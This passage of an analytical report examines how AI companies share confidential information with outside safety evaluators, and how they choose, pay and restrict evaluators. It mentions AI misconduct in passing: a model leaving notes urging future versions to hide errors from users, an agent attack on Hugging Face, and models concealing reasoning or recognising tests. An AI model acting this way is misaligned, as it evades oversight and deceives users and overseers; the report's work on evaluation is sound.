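| Raw chains of thought | Rivals train their own models on them | "The model's reasoning shows no plan to deceive testers" | Strong |
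| Weights | Thieves run the model without safeguards | "We looked inside the model and found no sign that it recognises tests" | Strong if the evaluator takes a copy, slight if the work stays on the company's machines |
| Safeguard details and dangerous test results | Criminals evade the safeguards or follow the instructions | "Our filters stop nearly all requests about weapons" | Slight for access, strong for publication |
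| Customer data | The company breaks privacy law or its contracts | "Serious misuse is rare" | Moderate |
| Legally privileged papers | The company loses the right to withhold them in court | "Our lawyers advised that this release followed our safety policy" | Strong for the advice, slight for the facts behind it |
| Computing power and product plans | Rivals and investors react early | "We spend a fifth of our computing power on safety research" | Slight |

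Disclosing training methods could show a rival how to make training cheaper or a model more capable. An evaluator checking for sandbagging would want to know which behaviour the company rewarded. In reinforcement learning, the choice of tasks and rewards can be a large part of a method's value, so it is hard to show the evaluator what was rewarded without revealing what a rival would want. Architecture is less of a problem because an evaluator can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without knowing how many layers it has, although someone studying its activations would need to know.

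*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) describes how researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, which was possible only because they could inspect its contents. To inspect a closed model's training data, they would need the company to give them access. No company in the index reported how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model.

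Companies worry about legal risk as well as copying. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A confidentiality agreement offers limited protection against that risk, because a court may order an evaluator to reveal what they saw.

Disclosing a model's chain of thought could help a rival copy it through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of a better one. The rival could then train on the reasoning behind each answer as well as the answer itself. Companies can reduce this risk by releasing only a summary of the reasoning, but a summary is also less useful to evaluators, because it might leave out the one sentence in which the model writes that it is probably being tested.

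Theft of a model's weights is a commercial loss and a safety problem, and the company can't undo it. Evaluators need to run operations on the weights, but they can do so without taking a copy away. Wan and colleagues believe companies can disclose general information about how they guard their weights with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed theft protections, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

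Information about safeguards and dangerous results is risky mainly when it is published. A company can show an evaluator a prompt that defeats its filters, and the evaluator can report that the attack worked in, say, 12 of 200 attempts without printing the prompt. Fear of misuse is therefore a weak reason to withhold the success rate, though it is a good reason to withhold the prompt. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published some results on how well their safeguards worked, but no company in the index published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.

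**Customer data.** Companies have duties to the people whose conversations they store, even when sharing data with a trusted evaluator. They can often share totals instead of the conversations. Anthropic, for instance, has published findings from a million consumer conversations. An evaluator who sees only totals has to trust the company's method of classifying the conversations, and might ask to check it on a sample with names and other identifying details removed.

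American courts generally let a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Showing them to an outsider can forfeit this right, known as privilege, even if the outsider promises secrecy. Such a promise better protects trade secrets. Privilege usually covers the advice and not the underlying facts, so an evaluator investigating an incident can still ask for the logs and interview the engineers. Disclosure becomes harder if the company has its lawyers run the investigation, because the most complete account of what happened may then be a document the company can't share without risking privilege.

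Few safety claims depend on details of a company's computing power or product plans. The exceptions include a promise to devote a certain share of computing power to safety, and a claim to have told evaluators about every large training run. Wan and colleagues credit DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with disclosing how it divides its computing power internally, so at least one well-known company was willing to share this information. Evaluators need some notice of release dates to schedule their work, but can usually do without the rest of the product plan.

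### How the number of people matters

Companies often limit a secret to a small group because each additional person makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of n people who know the secret leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. They all keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This illustrative calculation is this reference's own and uses assumed numbers. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% for 6 people and 18% for 40.

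The calculation omits the employees who know the secret. Suppose there are 500 of them, each with the same p. The chance of a leak is then 91.8% without any evaluators, and 6 evaluators raise it to 92.1%. If only 20 employees know, the same 6 evaluators raise it from 9.5% to 12.2%. Outsiders add more risk to a secret that few insiders share, such as an unannounced training method, than to one that half the company knows.

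Companies worry about losing confidential information through their own staff. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI employees. A judge dismissed the case in 2026, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used such information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

Leaks are also correlated. If 40 evaluators keep their notes on one badly secured server, a single break-in could expose all the notes. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance of a leak stays at 0.5% however many people take part. But a leak is harder to trace in a group of 40 than in a group of 6, which may make each person less careful.

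The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A 3% chance of losing something worth $1 million is an expected loss of $30,000, which a company might accept. The same chance of losing model weights worth $10 billion is an expected loss of $300 million, not counting any harm to people whom a thief might attack with the model.

### Competition, safety and liability

Stanford CRFM's May 2024 entry on GPT-4 quoted OpenAI's one sentence about competition and safety to explain zeros for data size, computing power, hardware, training time, energy use and carbon emissions. This supports the complaint that companies use competition and safety interchangeably as reasons for withholding information. Whitmer and Rashkovich see a familiar pattern, since food, drug and car companies also fought disclosure rules, and industries have often called such rules an attack on trade secrets.

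The companies' best reply is that the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy often coincide. A training method that helps a commercial rival may also help a hostile government, and a thief who takes the weights harms both the company and the public. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in 2023 that safety becomes a stronger reason for secrecy as models become more capable. I find this reply persuasive for weights and some training methods, but it does not explain why a company should withhold its energy use or the size of its dataset.

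In court, xAI defended its secrecy mainly on commercial grounds, saying that disclosure could be "economically devastating" and would reduce the value of its trade secrets to zero. This is only modest evidence about the industry's real motives, because trade-secret protection depends on economic value and xAI's lawyers therefore had a strong reason to emphasise it.

A company's reason for withholding information determines which restrictions make sense. If the worry is competition, the company needs to keep the information from rivals, and an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is not a rival. But an evaluator who works for several developers could carry an idea from one to another without copying a document. The company can limit who on the evaluation team sees its most valuable methods, and lift the restriction once those methods are out of date. If the worry is misuse,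 the information may need protection for much longer, and the company has reason to control both who the evaluators are and how they store it.

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. A company that does this can't easily argue that confidentiality rules out evaluators altogether.

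Companies may also withhold information for fear of being sued, a reason distinct from competition and safety. Wan and colleagues note that strong test scores help sell a model, whereas publishing its risks could expose the developer to lawsuits. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

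## How companies choose, vet and pay outside evaluators

A confidentiality agreement lets a company show its secrets to outsiders without publishing them, but the company still picks the outsiders. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed a White House accord that encourages work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* pointed out that the one-page accord has no rules on how such reviews should work. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written their own rules.

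### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic set out four requirements for its embedded evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarised them:

- Expertise, which includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.
- Independence, meaning no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.
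- Access that extends to training and safeguards.
- Freedom to publish.

Anthropic gives some outside evaluators more access and freedom to publish than others. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that the company is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds access similar to an employee's. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is in the first.

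The first tier works like probation. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review. An evaluator that wants to move up a tier has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and Reuters mentions no fixed test for moving up.

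OpenAI published its own priorities and principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two definitions they rest on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, such as "our filters stop nearly all requests about weapons". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and states the uncertainties and risks that remain.

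OpenAI wants outside assessors to work in four areas, which Punto Informatico also lists:

- **Safety cases** for training, evaluation, internal use and release. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether the training rewards deception.
- **Critical safeguards.** Assessors would test whether these withstand attempts to get around them.
- **Dangerous capabilities** in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.
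- **Serious misalignment incidents**, in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI also set out seven principles for the work. Press accounts group them differently, but together the accounts cover a clear scope agreed in advance; access in proportion to the question and within legal and security limits; transparent standards and methods; competent assessors; independence, with conflicts of interest disclosed; time for the company to fix problems before publication; and responsible publication, with confidential details removed.

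Outsiders can check some of these requirements much more easily than others.

| Requirement | Set by | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Both | The evaluator's earlier published work |
| No shares in the company | Anthropic | Very little, unless team members declare their holdings |
| Financial independence | Both, in different words | A non-profit's total income from its tax filings, though usually not its donors |
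| No operational dependence | Anthropic | Only what the evaluator discloses about free computing power and early access |
| Scope agreed in advance | OpenAI | The announced scope, and any proposal the evaluator published first |
| Sufficient or proportionate access | Both | The evaluator's own account of what was missing |
| Transparent methods | OpenAI | The published report |
| Time to fix problems | OpenAI | The delay, if the report gives the dates |
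| Freedom to publish | Both, with limits | A public complaint about redactions, but not a report that never appeared |

Most of these checks depend on the evaluator's own disclosures, and evaluators who are too close to the company are the most likely to leave something out.

### From proposal to contract

An evaluator can propose a scope, but the company must agree to it before work can begin. METR published a proposal for an alignment assessment in October. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The first phase covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's statement in thezvi's post, but it can't switch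 to another run it finds more worrying.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, objected to this approach. He argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded auditing can't achieve its aims if auditors are "hired to do a specific job". OpenAI had fired him and two colleagues in October, so he is hardly a neutral critic. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak believes the real reason was how he communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI responded to the general criticism by saying that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

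Evaluators have little power to insist on a wider scope. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received four days.

The company may also vet individual evaluators. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessor's team. This is reasonable, because one careless or dishonest person could leak a training method. But it would also let a company reject a researcher because their last report was harsh, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

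Voluntary disclosure is the main tool for handling conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about conflicts and how the evaluation took place. SecureBio's lost day is public because SecureBio answered those questions. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills it needs against potential bias. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Banning all past ties would therefore exclude many of the most capable people, but if disclosure is the only requirement, readers have to judge how much each tie matters.

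A cooling-off period is a compromise between these two rules. It makes people wait a fixed time between working for a company and evaluating it, whichever comes first. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors who later join the companies they assessed. They also note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so someone who left recently may have both the right skills and a stake in the result. Press accounts of Anthropic's requirements and OpenAI's principles mention no cooling-off period.

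To protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed a different restriction, which would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. It would not stop an evaluator from joining the company they had just reviewed.

Neither company appears to have published its full contracts or named the organisations it rejected or the individuals it declined to approve. Without those names, outsiders cannot tell whether a company chose the best evaluators available or the most agreeable ones.

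### The evaluators they chose

METR is the only evaluator with embedded or planned work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. OpenAI plans to have METR do two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring. The best argument for choosing METR is its experience, which goes back to the tests of GPT-4.

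Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That response doesn't address personal ties, several of which METR has disclosed. It shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company staff.

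METR also depends on the companies for access. It disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of some computing power, give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". This has influenced what it publishes. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. When METR and Redwood Research reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. In both cases METR stood by its conclusions. Still, METR avoids comparing companies in order to keep them taking part, so readers won't learn from it which company is safest.

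OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower jobs. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The work is similar to the training-run assessment Apollo had been offering since July. Transluce, a non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics have generally accepted that these organisations are capable but have complained about the limits on their access.

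Goodfire is hard to classify, but it is closer to a red-teamer than to an auditor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for this work, though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

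The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that has had one such offer may hope for another, and its owners could lose a great deal of money if it embarrassed the likely buyer. This doesn't make Goodfire's technical work less useful to OpenAI, but a favourable report from Goodfire should reassure the public less than the same report from an organisation with nothing to sell.

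SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. The subject closely matches SecureBio's expertise. The main weakness of the arrangement is that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The most disputed choice was Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI as a reason for the partnership. That knowledge could help an evaluator spot failures that appear only in everyday use. It is less relevant to detecting a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, though the planned work also includes red-teaming and alignment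 assessments.

Anthropic is paying Accenture, and the two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced an expanded partnership and an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help Accenture's clients adopt AI. A finding that Anthropic's model, Claude, is unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own business. NPR reported that the companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this potential conflict, and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

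Koivula and Tlaie describe the precedent of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from it, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's position differs in that its other income comes from customers who use Anthropic's models as well as from its relationship with Anthropic. The incentive is similar, though, because an unfavourable report could cost either firm more than its fee for writing it.

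### The open letter and Anthropic's position

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, and the number of signatories later passed 200. As a minimum, they wrote, evaluators should:

- not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies;
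- not have other significant commercial business with them;
- not accept payment that depends on the findings.

The letter allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so Anthropic's fee to Accenture could be acceptable. Their business group is much harder to reconcile with the letter's ban on other significant commercial business. Goodfire meets the ownership condition because the reported purchase did not happen. Whether it meets the commercial condition depends on what else it does for OpenAI.

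Anthropic says it pays Accenture because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. This reasonably answers the question of fees, but not the letter's objection to other business. According to Clubic's summary, Anthropic's October requirements rule out "financial or operational dependence", which may or may not cover such business. Accenture is a very large firm and might argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, even though it profits from the relationship.

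Anthropic could reasonably reply that while the field is so small, an evaluator with some conflict of interest is better than none, especially if other evaluators work alongside it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. The reply is strongest when several evaluators examine the same question. If only Accenture examined a safeguard, METR's work elsewhere at Anthropic would not make up for Accenture's conflict.

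### Who pays

**Payment by the company** is the quickest arrangement, because the company has the money and wants the work done. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Koivula and Tlaie warn that small assessors can easily come to rely on a single client, and cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour.

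A ban on payments tied to the findings doesn't remove this pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer provides 60% of an evaluator's income, and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator an expected 18% of its income (0.6 × 0.3). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

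A company can give an evaluator free use of its models and computers but pay no fee. OpenAI is giving Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for its tests, though Apollo may also be paid. Some support of this kind is almost unavoidable, because the evaluator has to run the company's model somewhere. Free use doesn't let the evaluator profit from a favourable report, but the company can withdraw it, and the evaluator can't buy access to an unreleased model from anyone else.

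**Philanthropy.** METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments may cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR can now turn down a company's money far more easily. It took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic said in September that METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

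An evaluator's donors can also have a financial interest in AI companies. METR states that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives, but this leaves open whether it accepts money from investors in those companies. A published list of its major donors and their holdings in AI companies would answer that question better than a general assurance.

Some evaluators are businesses funded by private investors. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew this year from eight employees to about 30. Investment makes a firm less dependent on any one developer at first, but investors expect it to find paying customers eventually, and AI developers are obvious candidates.

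Developers could pay into a common fund that they don't control, which would then pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie take the German TÜV inspection system as a model. That system began after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, killing someone, and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. A government can also pay for evaluation out of taxes, as Britain does with UK AISI.

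Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would remove their fear of losing a fee, but they could still fear losing access. METR works without the companies' money and still feels pressure to stay on good terms with them. A pool would solve more of the problem if its managers also assigned evaluators to companies, and developers had to give a reason for objecting to one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

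### Rivals as reviewers

A competitor has the expertise and computing power to test a model, and doesn't need the other company's money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from alignment tests of each other's models. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, while general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI said the approach helped ensure that each company's models face new and challenging tests.

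The companies tested models that were already public, so the tests could not influence the decision to release them. Nothing in VentureBeat's account suggests that either company saw the other's weights, training data or incident records, which companies have good reason to keep from rivals. Competitors can therefore provide skilled black-box testing, but they are poorly placed to answer questions that require deeper access.

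When two companies test each other's models, each has conflicting incentives. Each would gain commercially from finding an embarrassing fault in the other's model. But when both publish at the same time, each knows the other can publish damaging findings too, which may lead both to soften their criticism. An outsider could reduce that risk by choosing the tests in advance and requiring both companies to publish every result.

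### Who gets left out

Researchers have complained for years that companies choose their own evaluators from a small group. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking companies to allow good-faith testing by outsiders, as ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported. Many companies' terms of service prohibited the kind of testing that finds faults, and researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. As a result, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*, only a fairly small group of researchers, selected by the companies, had legal permission to test models already in use.

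Companies have repeatedly chosen some of the same evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its testers. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute recorded the British institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research as testers of an early version of an Anthropic model. OpenAI again chose METR and Apollo, among others, in November 2026.

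There is strong evidence of a geographical bias. METR, Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio are American, and Apollo and Faculty are British. The experts who tested GPT-4 before its release also came mostly from English-speaking Western countries, so the bias has changed little since 2023. It could affect results as well as fairness, because a team that works mainly in English may not notice when safeguards fail in other languages. Supporters of the 2024 letter pointed out that independent researchers had found such failures in languages with little training data.

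Companies give most of the access to the same groups partly because few organisations can examine a large training run. Freedman puts the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen, and METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But the shortage is partly a result of companies' earlier choices, since organisations learn to do this work by getting access, and most have had little.

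Academics have taken part as individual experts, including in the tests of GPT-4, but the two companies have not named any university group as an embedded evaluator. Other academics gain access by becoming employees, which means they are no longer outsiders. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, listed economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind, and noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary in these fields. A university that wanted to keep such academics available as outside evaluators would have trouble matching the pay or the access.

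The claim that companies avoid critics is weaker. METR and Redwood published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face incident in August, but OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, where Sasha Luccioni worked when she criticised the secrecy around GPT-4. Companies seem willing to invite critics who share their concern about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

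OpenAI's outside assessments do less for critics concerned about copyright, bias or the treatment of people whose data the company uses. None of these subjects is among OpenAI's four areas, and none of its four assessors has the job of examining them. For example, Ben Schmidt's question about which biases GPT-4's training data contained would fall outside all four assessments.

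## What evaluators may see, whom they may question and what they may publish

Once a company and an evaluator agree on what to examine, they must also settle which systems the evaluator may access, which employees it may talk to, and how much of its findings will be published. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to different terms in autumn 2026, and OpenAI's terms differed for each of its four assessors.

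In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted a large say in what outside reviewers published because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic then made some concessions, according to a person familiar with its talks. On 14 October, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks in its offices. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November.

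### The agreements side by side

The table gives the terms as of the end of November 2026. Anthropic's terms come from press reports of its announcement. Transluce listed its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For the other three assessors, the terms come from press coverage and from statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. "Not stated" means the term appears in none of these sources, though the contract may still cover it.

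| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and models | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can open, except customer data, legally privileged papers and, usually, architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and data, training records, monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety-case papers | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Model internals during training; otherwise only "deep access" |
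| Duration | Not stated | Four months, start date not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated | Not stated |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest names | Interviews not mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories; METR may criticise it publicly | OpenAI can request it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information | Not stated | Not stated |
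| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None over conclusions, but a limit on using what employees say | None over the report as a whole | Not stated | Not stated |
| Results on unreleased models | Not stated | Not stated | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Appeals | No internal route stated | Not stated | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | Not stated | Not stated |

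The two columns on the right are mostly empty. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limits of the work, so it will probably disclose more of its OpenAI terms when it publishes. Goodfire seems less likely to do the same, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

### What each evaluator can open

METR's six employees at Anthropic appear to have the broadest access. They use company laptops and internal tools, with permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They normally cannot see model architecture. Clubic explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. However, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

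Evaluators can answer most safety questions without knowing the architecture. An important exception came up this year, when people at several AI companies discussed designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Reading such a model's chain of thought would reveal less of its reasoning, and an evaluator who didn't know the design couldn't tell how much was missing. If Anthropic built a model like this, METR would need the approval process to work.

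Anthropic also keeps what the six see from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This is a sensible precaution because METR is also due to work at OpenAI, but it means the six can't ask a colleague outside the team to check a conclusion that depends on confidential evidence.

OpenAI ties access more closely to particular questions. Apollo's question is about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to get around the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under human control. OpenAI has already seen something similar. During training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will examine four claims:

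- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

For the first claim, Apollo can read relevant training data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning text. For the second, it can send its own queries to checkpoints.

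The third claim looks harder to check. OpenAI has promised access to its monitoring systems and to the behaviour they flagged, including the attempts they caught. Apollo also needs a sample of unflagged activity to look for attempts the monitors missed. OpenAI's published list doesn't mention such a sample, although access to the monitoring systems might include it.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might make OpenAI look bad. Apollo can't easily enforce this promise, because if OpenAI says a dataset is too valuable to share, Apollo can't inspect it to check whether it would also make OpenAI look bad.

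Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions. Readers will know what access was refused, though a refusal won't prove that OpenAI has something to hide. This disclosure is especially useful because Transluce is judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see only "select" tests. If OpenAI chooses the tests, it could leave out the weak ones.

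METR's planned alignment assessment at OpenAI is better suited to finding what the company has missed, because METR can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and transcripts of the model's behaviour in training and tests, then design its own searches and experiments. This work must stay within what OpenAI calls "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Mother Jones noted that OpenAI did not define this phrase. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is based on a preliminary agreement.

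The new arrangements give evaluators much more time. When two METR employees and a Redwood Research colleague investigated the Hugging Face attack in summer 2026, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Transluce will have up to 28 working days, not counting Christmas Day and New Year's Day, which is more than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Whether that is enough to review a company's alignment tests depends on how many tests Transluce sees, which neither side has announced.

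### How the publication rules work

A veto lets a company stop a finding from being published, while a redaction right lets it remove particular information from the report. The difference can be smaller than it sounds. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model hid its errors in 9% of runs after the company began rewarding shorter reports, and that the risk of concealment is therefore moderate. A company with a veto could suppress all of this, but even a broad redaction right would let it cut the percentage and the detail about rewards, so that readers would have to take the evaluator's word that the risk is moderate.

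Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions. Reuters described these as narrowly defined, and Clubic described them as limited to categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The categories of information that Anthropic may redact are less clear. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged legal information and details of model architecture, but Reuters and Clubic say METR normally can't see any of the three. If those were the only categories, Anthropic would seldom have anything to redact.

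On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material.

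A right to redact anything non-public is hard to reconcile with a short list of narrow categories. This assessment may have had its own terms, or the categories may be much broader than the October coverage suggested. Either way, METR's account is better evidence than Anthropic's announcement of how the arrangement works, because METR was describing redactions that had happened.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, not a concern that the evidence would help a criminal, though it can also be a safety reason if faster rivals make everyone less careful. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

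Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers lose little by relying on a competent evaluator when the evidence is clear. The redactions matter more here because other experts might weigh the evidence differently, and they can't do so without seeing it.

**OpenAI and Apollo.** Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives created by training and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

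The rule against removing unfavourable findings protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. Suppose Apollo finds that a particular reward taught a model to conceal its reasoning. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the details because the reward is a trade secret, and the removal would also spare OpenAI some embarrassment. Apollo could still publish its conclusion that training had encouraged concealment, but a rival developer could not learn which reward to avoid.

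**OpenAI and Transluce.** Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If redactions meaningfully affect Transluce's conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly.

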